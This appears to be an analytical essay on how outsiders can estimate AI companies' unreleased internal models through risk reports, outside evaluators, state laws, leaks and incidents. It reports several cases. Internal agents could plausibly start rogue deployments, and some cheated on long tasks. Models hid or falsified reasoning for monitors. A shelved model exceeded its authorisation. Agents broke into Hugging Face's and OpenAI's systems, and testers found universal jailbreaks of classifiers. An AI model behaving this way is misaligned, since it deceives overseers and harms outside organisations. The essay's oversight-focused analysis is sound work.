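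thezvi thinks that the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was worth several ordinary releases. Because Anthropic compared Model 2's smaller improvement with that jump, he infers that Model 2 must be multiple releases ahead for internal purposes. The inference seems too strong. The comparison puts a ceiling on the improvement and no floor under it, so a gain of a single ordinary release would fit it equally well. The best reading is probably a lead of a month or so in general ability and a larger one, which nobody outside can convert into months, in AI research. That is also where Fable 5's filters leave outsiders least able to test Anthropic's products.

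According to Axios, Anthropic wrote that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" and that it was less confident in its assessment than before. Researchers call such tests saturated. Two models that complete nearly every task get nearly the same score, even if one could do much harder work than the other. Six months earlier, in February, Anthropic had written that it hoped to develop new ways to assess research ability, especially as its current methods saturated.

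A saturated test can hide a gain but cannot produce a false one, so a foreign reader should treat small reported improvements from a strong model as minimum estimates, unless the test is also noisy. Anthropic says that AI has not yet doubled the pace of its progress compared with the time before AI helped, which is the threshold at which it would begin to worry about models improving themselves. If this is correct, a rival state would find this limit on the speed-up from internal models more useful than most benchmark scores, because it bears on how quickly the company's lead could grow. But Anthropic's confidence in the conclusion is declining, and the conclusion rests partly on evidence softer than tests, such as staff surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, asks for a bigger sample, different framing and finer answer options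 in those surveys.

### Why Anthropic kept Model 2 inside

Anthropic's explanation is that Model 2 is one of its exploratory versions. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, instead cites increased concern over cybersecurity and misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions). The OECD marks the summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

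The summary probably combined two true statements. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and said it had no plans to release Model 2. Axios put both in one headline. But the rating covers Anthropic's models in general, and neither Axios nor SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying that it was withholding Model 2 because of the rating. Anthropic had prominently cited danger as its reason for withholding Mythos Preview, so its different account of Model 2 deserves some credit.

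Anthropic has explained how Model 2 came to exist without a release date, but not why it kept the model internal after finding it better than anything it sold. It calls the model "exploratory", which understates how heavily staff use it. thezvi suggests several plausible reasons for not releasing it: Model 2 may be too specialised for customers, it may be too dangerous, or a release might speed up rivals. He adds that customers have been slow to take up Fable 5, which he thinks would favour holding back a successor. These reasons are compatible with one another and with Anthropic's statement.

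Anthropic's reason for not releasing Model 2 hardly matters for an estimate of present capability, because the company had the model either way, but it does matter for a forecast. If Model 2 was an experiment, its improvements should reach customers in the next ordinary product. If Anthropic considered it dangerous, customers would wait until suitable filters were ready, as they did for Fable 5, and would then get only some of the improvements. If the company feared helping its competitors, the abilities most useful for AI research might never appear in a product.

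### The timing and the gaps of risk reports

Risk reports are the better place to look for unreleased models because they are not tied to a product, but even an accurate one can mislead. Anthropic's February report named Opus 4.6 as the company's most capable model and the one its staff used most. That may have been true when the facts were collected, but staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview before the end of the month. A foreign analyst who relied on the report would have been wrong about Anthropic's most capable model until late March, when leaked drafts revealed Mythos Preview.

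Anthropic's rules make such gaps likely. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. It published the April documents on Mythos Preview under this rule because the model went to partners. Anthropic did not release Model 2 to any customer, so the public had to wait for the next periodic report.

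Risk reports come out three to six months apart, and each has a cut-off about a month before publication. A model that enters internal use just before a cut-off is therefore reported about a month later, while one that enters the day after goes unreported for four to seven months. Mythos Preview's general abilities reached the public in three and a half months, so a comparable model could be used inside the company and then matched by a public product before any risk report mentioned it.

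Anthropic has shortened the delay between the evidence cut-off and publication of its reports. For its 2025 pilot report, it relied largely on evidence up to 20 August and finalised the text on 26 October, 67 days later. For the August 2026 report, the delay was 30 days. thezvi comments that a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. If time horizons double every four months, the length of task a model can handle grows by a factor of about 1.2 in a month.

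Anthropic redacts the public versions of its February report and April update. It says it cuts passages from the April update that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic decides what to cut, but it shows the full text to its technical employees, an internal team that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and some external reviewers, who can object to the cuts. The public version of the February report omits one appendix. In the April update, a note about intellectual property marks a cut in the discussion of whether earlier findings on misalignment carry over to Mythos Preview.

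Cuts of this kind probably deprive a foreign reader of more information about methods than about capability. A test score reveals little about how to build a model, so a company can publish it with little risk. Competitors want to know the training process, which would also help a government judge whether an advance can continue. Anthropic says, for example, that Mythos Preview's gains beat the earlier trend for reasons other than AI-accelerated research. A rival would very much want to know whether the cause was a larger training run, which costs money each time, or a new technique, which also improves later models. Companies have strong reasons to keep such details secret.

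Anthropic has been frank about its safety failures. According to The Next Web, its August report discloses that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. The report also describes an instance of agents (AI systems that act on their own) working unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. thezvi, who was initially sceptical of the reports, now thinks they reveal a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose, provided that it isn't silently omitting the worst.

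When a company admits its mistakes, its capability figures become more believable, but they may still be incomplete. Admitting a lapse does some harm to a company's reputation and may earn it some trust, while describing its best model in detail could show rivals what to aim for. A company could therefore be open about its mistakes and still say little about its best model.

Anthropic also sets the thresholds against which it reports. thezvi notes that it changed several definitions in the August report. The definition for novel biological weapons became narrower and now covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He expects that if a leading company's model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would move the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects that a company would act on an obviously risky model that technically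 stayed below a threshold. A foreign reader therefore needs the definition in force at the time to interpret a finding that a model "does not cross" a threshold, and a change in rating between two reports may reflect a change in wording.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so by the time it came out. Anthropic did include a review written by its own model, Claude, which raised one of thezvi's concerns, that a company tends to manage whatever it knows it will measure.

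### GPT-6.1 Astra and the option to say nothing

OpenAI warned of GPT-6 Astra's possible hacking ability weeks before releasing it and published a system card. Much less is public about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

A foreign observer can learn from this disclosure that the model existed, that OpenAI thought it was close enough to ready to plan a release date, and that it had a behavioural fault, but not how capable it was. The version number suggests an improvement on Astra rather than a new generation, but companies choose version numbers for marketing as much as for accuracy. A developer that cancels a release may also not publish the system card.

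When a developer withholds a model because of a behavioural fault, it is hard to predict how long the model will stay unreleased. More training might fix the fault in weeks, and the developer could then sell the result under another name. By November, OpenAI's published chart of base models included a GPT-6.2 Astra. The name does not show whether this was the shelved GPT-6.1 after further work or a different model. Observers will estimate OpenAI's internal lead differently depending on whether they count GPT-6.1 as permanently withheld or as an early version of GPT-6.2.

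Meta's benchmark results for the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth helped to advertise two smaller models trained partly on its outputs, and Meta chose the tests and the competing models. Such results have some value as evidence because outside testing after release could expose exaggeration and embarrass the company, but this deterrent disappears if the model is never released.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seems a less likely source of long documents about internal models. thezvi recalls a remark by Musk that it has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. He is not certain that this is literally true, and a company can disclose capabilities without such a department. Still, the detailed accounts of Mythos Preview and Model 2 came out of safety work, and a company that does less of that work would have less to publish.

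Developers can stay silent about their unreleased models, except where laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act require disclosure. A silent company may have nothing better than its products, or it may have a model a year ahead of them. An analyst who counts only the internal models that companies have announced in effect assumes that the silent companies have none.

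Assuming that developers have no internal models beyond those they disclose biases comparisons between countries. Suppose country B's released models trail country A's by six months, and developers in both countries have internal models three months ahead of their products. If A's developers disclose theirs and B's do not, an analyst who makes this assumption will conclude that B is nine months behind, when the true figure is six. A will look further ahead the more its companies disclose, and the error will be largest when B's undisclosed models are furthest ahead of its released ones.

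## What outside evaluators and home governments are shown

Some independent evaluators, government testing institutes and regulators receive confidential information about developers' internal models, usually on condition that they repeat only part of it.

### METR's month inside four companies

METR, which had argued in 2025 for testing models before internal use, carried out the first assessment of internal models at several companies at once, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer). Each also supplied non-public information about the model's capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.

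METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its confidential facts METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but, unlike in some earlier arrangements, had no right to approve it. Because METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, it can repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not a company is about to launch a product.

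For safety purposes, METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

To answer that question, METR had to measure what the agents could do, and a foreign government would read those results first. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as rewriting an existing program or finding security flaws, provided that progress was easy to check. They did significantly worse on problems that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. The evidence included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of how they use AI. One benchmark, MirrorCode,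 makes an agent recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. METR also found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, so unchecked scores would have been too high.

From these findings, a foreign reader can infer the minimum capability of the best American internal models of early 2026, but not how far they were ahead of public models. METR combined its tests of internal models with tests of public ones and with published work such as system cards.

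The pilot's terms also weaken it as evidence. A company could leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its information. The public therefore knows that four companies stayed, but not whether any others joined and left, and a company with something alarming to hide would have had the most reason to leave.

Companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing fact was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says companies removed some interesting details that the report does not mention. METR states that nothing important is missing except where the report says so, but this covers only the risk of rogue deployment. A defence ministry might care a great deal about a capability that has little bearing on that risk.

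METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to protect its working relationships. These choices would matter less to a foreign government that wants to know how strong the best American model is than to an investor choosing between OpenAI and Google. That holds only if the company with the best model took part, and xAI was not among the four that did.

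METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment window closed. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview during the window, so an assessor with access to the company's best model could have known about it before the March leak. Readers of the public report got no advance notice, because Anthropic had announced the model before the report came out.

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second cross-company report seems to have appeared by the end of November. METR published two narrower studies that month. One covers only Anthropic, and the other, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), evaluates public models.

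### Government testing before release

The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before the public gets them. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. Government testers found several ways around these filters, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request). The companies used the results to strengthen the filters. A tester who can examine the filters is much less likely to mistake a filtered model for a weak one, as a foreign laboratory testing the launch version of Fable 5 might have done.

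There are few public figures on how long the institutes get access to models. The nearest comparison is METR's three weeks of access to GPT-5 before its release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. If a developer used a model internally for three months and gave a government institute access for the last three weeks, the institute would have a three-week advantage over a foreign government, but neither would have tested the model during the first ten weeks.

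Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model shortly before launch. Apollo adds that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Because this testing is timed to releases, a model that its developer never plans to release may never reach the testers, so a home government that relies on them can also underestimate its own companies.

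### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem by working inside a company for months with access close to that of its own staff. OpenAI tried a limited version from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the premises, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers of the summary could not tell whether anything was missing.

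In September, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees got company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. Anthropic cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material.

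Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture from the evaluators. Knowing the architecture, or design of the network, would help an outsider judge how easily another country could build something similar. Even the best-placed evaluators will therefore know more about what Anthropic's models can do than about how they work.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR is at the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after its current review.

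On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research and METR, for a first phase of embedded evaluations. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that it and five other companies signed in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but judges that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. He hopes the first phase will lead to that access.

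Companies still choose who examines them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the paper says that neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. The paper appeared in January 2026, before that year's pilots gave evaluators deeper access. But none of the published terms suggests that an evaluator could now rule out a hidden model with confidence, and a foreign reader of the evaluator's report is even less able to do so.

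### What METR learned at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR also examined the pace of research at Anthropic, in a project separate from the embedded team, and published the results on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of the data in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). METR saw benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, the history of algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents and forecasts of a future model's results. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff, though Anthropic put some especially sensitive topics off limits.

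METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its best estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up and thinks that most of it probably comes from the use of AI in research.

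METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Over a year, progress at 1.9 times the old rate, rather than 1.7 times, adds the equivalent of 2.4 months at the old rate, or about 1.3 months at the new one. This estimate is rough, since 1.7 lies well inside METR's confidence interval, but it illustrates that leaving out unreleased models can make a country's progress look slower as well as its best model look weaker.

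An observer who saw only the public models might have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz says their scores could also be explained by a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the usual rate. He was always sceptical of that explanation, but he thinks it became untenable only once the internal models' scores were public.

The report also named Anthropic's recent internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Model 2, whose training ended in July, followed by Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic's August risk report could not have covered Models 3 and 4 because its information stopped at 15 July. An outside evaluator can therefore provide newer information between a company's own reports.

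Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of what METR found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It also cut the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR could state that it had seen more than it published and that some findings depended on the unpublished material.

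Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Those others would include Chinese laboratories.

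Even with this access, METR could not arrive at a precise figure. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR says it would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one. An intelligence service that obtained every page would probably have ended up with a similar range.

METR's access allowed it to disagree with Anthropic. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress. METR read the private version of the report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A foreign reader who relied on the August report would have been too confident that the threshold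 had not been crossed.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, worries about relying on judgements of this kind. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity six weeks before the report, she argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. The science is young, and companies don't make claims in a standard form that outsiders could check. Her concern applies even more to a foreign ministry, which has fewer ways to assess METR's judgement and may suspect an American organisation of favouring American interests.

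### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and in force from January 2027, use nearly the same wording on internal models. As Kwon and Casper explain, large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review their safeguards before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally", and give the state a confidential summary of their assessments of internal risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

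Both laws require a public report on a model only when a third party gets access to it. If a developer keeps a model internal, it reports on the model's risks to state officials in confidence.

A quarterly summary can still reach those officials too late to give them much of a lead. Suppose a company sends one every three months and releases a new model two months after first using it internally. If internal use starts at a random point in the reporting cycle, a summary will fall due before the release two times in three, on average a month ahead. In the remaining third of cases, the public gets the model first. If the company never releases the model, a summary will cover it within three months. The law therefore gives a state its greatest advantage over foreign observers when a developer shelves a model, provided that the summary says enough for officials to recognise it.

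Illinois has also taken up the subject, in a measure called SB 315, which Kwon and Casper's comparison does not include.

In the European Union, the AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models cover internal use less directly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* finds that companies that sign the code must consider a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of risk and protect against models that sabotage work or copy themselves out of the company's systems. They must also tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including in developing other models. But detailed reports with test results are due only when a company places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, European officials mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

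### Where the rules fall short

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules and in a proposed American federal law. One is that their scope is unclear. Neither state law defines "extensive" internal use, so a company can argue that a model its engineers rely on every day is still in development. The EU act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not cover a company using AI to improve its products, but its limits are untested.

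Another gap is that the rules are written for a stable product. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, but the company need not report this separately if it judges each change too small to matter. An official who reads every quarterly summary may still have an outdated picture of the model.

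Regulators also cannot independently find out which internal systems exist. The state laws call for summaries but not the underlying test data, and neither provides a way to verify what a company says. The proposed federal law would let officials demand code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know whom to ask. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their models.

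Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose information on capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Capabilities include benchmark scores, the family relationship between internal and public models, and the share of a company's internal computing that goes to its internal models. Usage covers the tasks that staff give the models and how long the models work without human steering. Under safety mitigations, a company would describe its monitoring and its own attempts to defeat that monitoring. Governance includes who has access and which uses the company prohibits.

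Under the proposal, companies would update this information every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details. Of the four priority items, a rival state would care most about how an internal model's abilities differ from those of public models, because an honest answer would roughly describe how far the internal model is ahead.

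Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify such reports, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead because regulators can later use the reports as evidence against them. That protects a regulator, who can investigate a false statement, but a foreign government cannot do so and might even suspect that the home government was willing to let an understatement stand.

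### What reaches a rival state

These arrangements help foreign governments a little and home governments more. Suppose a home government and a foreign government both start out estimating that a company's internal lead is between zero and six months. An evaluator then finds that the lead is about four months and tells the home government in confidence, but publishes only that it is "substantial". The home government might narrow its estimate to between three and five months, and the foreign government to between two and six.

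The home government benefits only if the information reaches it. METR is a private organisation, and nothing in the public terms indicates that it shares its confidential findings with Washington. California's summaries go to state officials, although Kwon and Casper note that the state may pass reports on to the federal government. But the home government can demand the information, and Mowshowitz suggests Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report.

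Allies get part of this advantage. The British institute examines American companies' models and classifiers. The European Union obtains information because companies that want to sell there have to accept its rules. China has neither kind of access to the leading American developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their products there. Unless an agreement admits foreign inspectors, Beijing has to rely on what the companies and evaluators publish and what it can discover for itself.

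International commitments have so far allowed AI companies to show their home governments more than they publish. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment, and to give trusted parties, including their home governments, details that they could not publish.

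China has no publicly known counterpart to METR's company assessments or California's confidential summaries. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer services to the public in China that could influence public opinion. The measures exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so they do not cover purely internal models.

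Chinese officials may still know a good deal about such models, because they can question companies without a published law. American analysts don't see the answers, and they have no redactions like those that let readers in Beijing see when Anthropic is withholding something.

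## What leaks, staff accounts and incidents reveal

Much of what outsiders learned about unreleased models in 2026 came out by accident or against a company's wishes, rather than through deliberate disclosure by companies, evaluators or governments. Anthropic exposed its own files, employees talked to reporters, and models under test broke into other organisations' computers.

### The Mythos drafts

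Until 26 March 2026, anyone who knew how to query the system behind Anthropic's website could fetch close to 3,000 unpublished files. The publishing software made uploaded files public by default, and staff had not changed the setting. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reports that Anthropic ended public access to the files after Fortune alerted it. Anthropic also told the magazine that it was testing a new model, the most capable it had built.

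Most of the files were leftover images, but they included a draft post announcing Claude Mythos. The Decoder reports that the draft had two versions, differing only in the model's name. In the drafts, Anthropic claimed that it had finished training the model, that the model scored "dramatically higher" than Claude Opus 4.6 in programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and that it was far ahead of every other model at hacking. Readers could check most of these claims when Anthropic published the system card twelve days after the leak.

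The scores in Anthropic's card supported the comparison with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 77.8 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems from real software projects, and Opus 4.6 scored 53.4. On problems from the 2026 US mathematical olympiad for school students, Mythos Preview scored 97.6 and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3. The gains were small where Opus 4.6 already scored highly, as on a set of graduate-level science questions, where the score rose from 91.3 to 94.5.

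A foreign analyst could still have drawn the wrong conclusion, because Anthropic was comparing the model with its own previous best. On the olympiad problems, Mythos Preview was 55 points ahead of Anthropic's best public model but only about two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 95.2 per cent. On SWE-bench Pro, it led GPT-5.4 by 20 points. A leak from one company is weak evidence of a whole country's internal lead until someone compares the model with the best public model from any company there.

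The claim about hacking is harder to judge. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models in its hacking tests, so the card does not show how far ahead of other companies' models it was. Outside testers found that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed on a simulated industrial network. OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the comparison, later claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking test while producing about a third as much output. If OpenAI is right, Mythos Preview was "far ahead" for a few months at most.

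The leaked drafts were a poor guide to Anthropic's release plans, though they were more reliable about what the model could do. Anthropic intended to start with a small group of customers and widen access gradually, but by the announcement in April it had decided against a general release.

### How much a leak is worth

Fortune's story appeared a month after Anthropic's staff got access to the model and less than two weeks before the official announcement. A government that searched company websites for exposed files might have learned of the model earlier. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that AI coding tools make such searches much easier.

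The drafts were in the publishing system because Anthropic was preparing a launch. Companies prepare launches shortly before they happen, which probably explains the short head start. Nolan mentions that Apple exposed the names of new iPhones on its website in 2018, hours before presenting them. Anthropic did not plan to sell Model 2, so there would have been no draft announcement of it to leak. Leaks of launch material therefore tend to reveal models that outsiders were about to hear of anyway.

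Leaks from engineering systems could reveal more. Five days after the Mythos story, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the code exposed unreleased features and internal data on how models performed. Anthropic confirmed to Fortune (2026) that "some internal source code" had got out. Internal performance data is better evidence than a draft announcement because nobody wrote it to impress customers, though one product's code is mostly evidence about that product.

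Companies also have a motive to leak on purpose. The Decoder noted in March that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to go public later in the year and would probably time their strongest releases accordingly. A deliberate leak seems unlikely in the Mythos case, because the same store held a file whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave and a document about a private retreat for European chief executives, and the lapse embarrassed a company that markets itself on safety. The drafts were still advertising, though, so their claims are no more reliable for having leaked by accident.

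### What employees told Axios

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources. They told Mills that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they have released, and are struggling to make them safe enough to sell. According to the sources, the models have advanced quickly in mathematics, science, hacking and AI research. Some of the most advanced ones hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Mills also reports that no internal model yet far surpasses humans in virtually every field.

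Neither company disputed the claim about the strength of its unreleased models. OpenAI's spokesperson talked about new safety requirements. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself, which suggests that it has important internal models. But a company gains little by denying that its unreleased models are strong, and a denial would invite questions about how strong they are. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* collects reactions from the following hours, including a congressman's call for the employees to speak to the public directly, but no confirmation or denial that goes beyond the companies' statements to Axios.

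By then such models were known to exist. METR had named Anthropic's Models 3 and 4 on 5 November, and OpenAI had included an internal model in the chart it published on 22 November. The sources added an account of the debate inside the companies and the word "far". Anonymous testimony can establish that kind of debate quite well, since two dozen people are unlikely to invent the same argument among their colleagues.

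The word "far" is much weaker evidence, because it could mean three months of progress or a year. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 8 in a year. A government that assumed the wrong one would misjudge the internal lead by a factor of almost five.

The number of sources helps less than it seems to, because they did not all form their opinions independently. Colleagues see the same demonstrations and read the same internal messages, and some of Mills's sources work outside the two companies and may know the models only from hearsay. If *n* sources share a fraction *ρ* of the variance in their errors, they are worth

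*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent sources. With 24 sources and *ρ* = 0.5, that comes to about 1.9. Nobody knows the real value of *ρ*, but it would have to be very low for two dozen sources to count as anything like two dozen separate measurements.

Employees can also be sincerely wrong about a new model. In the first weeks after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, several claims circulated inside the company that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. A news story based on one of these claims would have exaggerated what the model did, even if its source was sincere.

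In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimates that its overall progress sped up by less than a factor of two, partly because testing new ideas also takes computing power. An outsider who heard "four times" from an employee could easily mistake it for the speedup of the whole company.

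Reporters also hear more from some employees than from others, since those who find a new model alarming have more reason to call than those who consider it an ordinary upgrade. Employees who hold shares might benefit from stories about powerful models, although the Axios story did not obviously help. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price in premarket trading that day, possibly for unrelated reasons.

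It is hard to say how late the information was because the sources gave no dates for the models. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator quoted by IBTimes UK, says attitudes among people he knows at the companies began to shift in June, as internal tests showed more capable and persistent models. If he is right, the public heard about it about five months after the staff did. But this is one person's impression, and it concerns the mood inside the companies more than any particular model.

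Staff accounts are most useful when they contain something outsiders can check later. In March The Decoder relayed a report that Sam Altman had told staff that OpenAI's upcoming model, Spud, could "really accelerate the economy". The release of GPT-5.5 confirmed that the model existed. The claim about the economy was too vague to check, and a chief executive who writes to his whole staff probably expects some of what he writes to reach the press.

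### The attack on Hugging Face

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July 2026, it knew only that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. OpenAI took responsibility five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI's description of the models changed over the next five weeks. Its original statement (OpenAI, 2026) called the stronger model used alongside GPT-5.6 Sol in the attack a "pre-release model", so a reader could reasonably have expected it to be released soon. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) added that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, described the model mainly responsible as a "highly capable, internal-only research model" of about the same scale as Sol.

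In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes that OpenAI later also said Astra was not involved. He argues that such changes do no harm as long as the company dates them, because readers can then see what it knew at each point. An analyst who recorded the July statement and did not check for updates would still have misclassified the model.

The investigation revealed another unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal model from the same family as Astra also gained unauthorized access to OpenAI's own systems, in a separate test on the same day as part of the main incident. The model may have been an early version of Astra.

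The research model had existed for some time by then. Willison (2026), a programmer who compiled a timeline from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, dates the start of its run to 7 May, although he wonders whether OpenAI meant a training run or an evaluation. The public therefore learned of the model at most 75 days after the run began. It learned at least a week later that the model was for internal use only. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company*, dates the first escape attempts to 9 July and the attack to 11 July, which puts OpenAI's admission ten days after the attack started.

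For part of that time, OpenAI did not know either. In Willison's timeline, the company discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. The forum post instead reports, in tentative wording, that the FBI telephoned OpenAI. In either version, a spy in OpenAI's management would not have known on 16 July which company was behind the attack.

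The attack has an advantage over a benchmark score as evidence of ability, because the models succeeded against real systems and OpenAI had no wish to advertise it. It sets a minimum for the unreleased model's hacking ability. It reveals less about how far that model was ahead of the public ones, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part, and both ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI says the unreleased model did most of the work, which suggests a real difference, but nobody has published how far Sol would have got alone. The result also depended on the number of agents and the defences they met.

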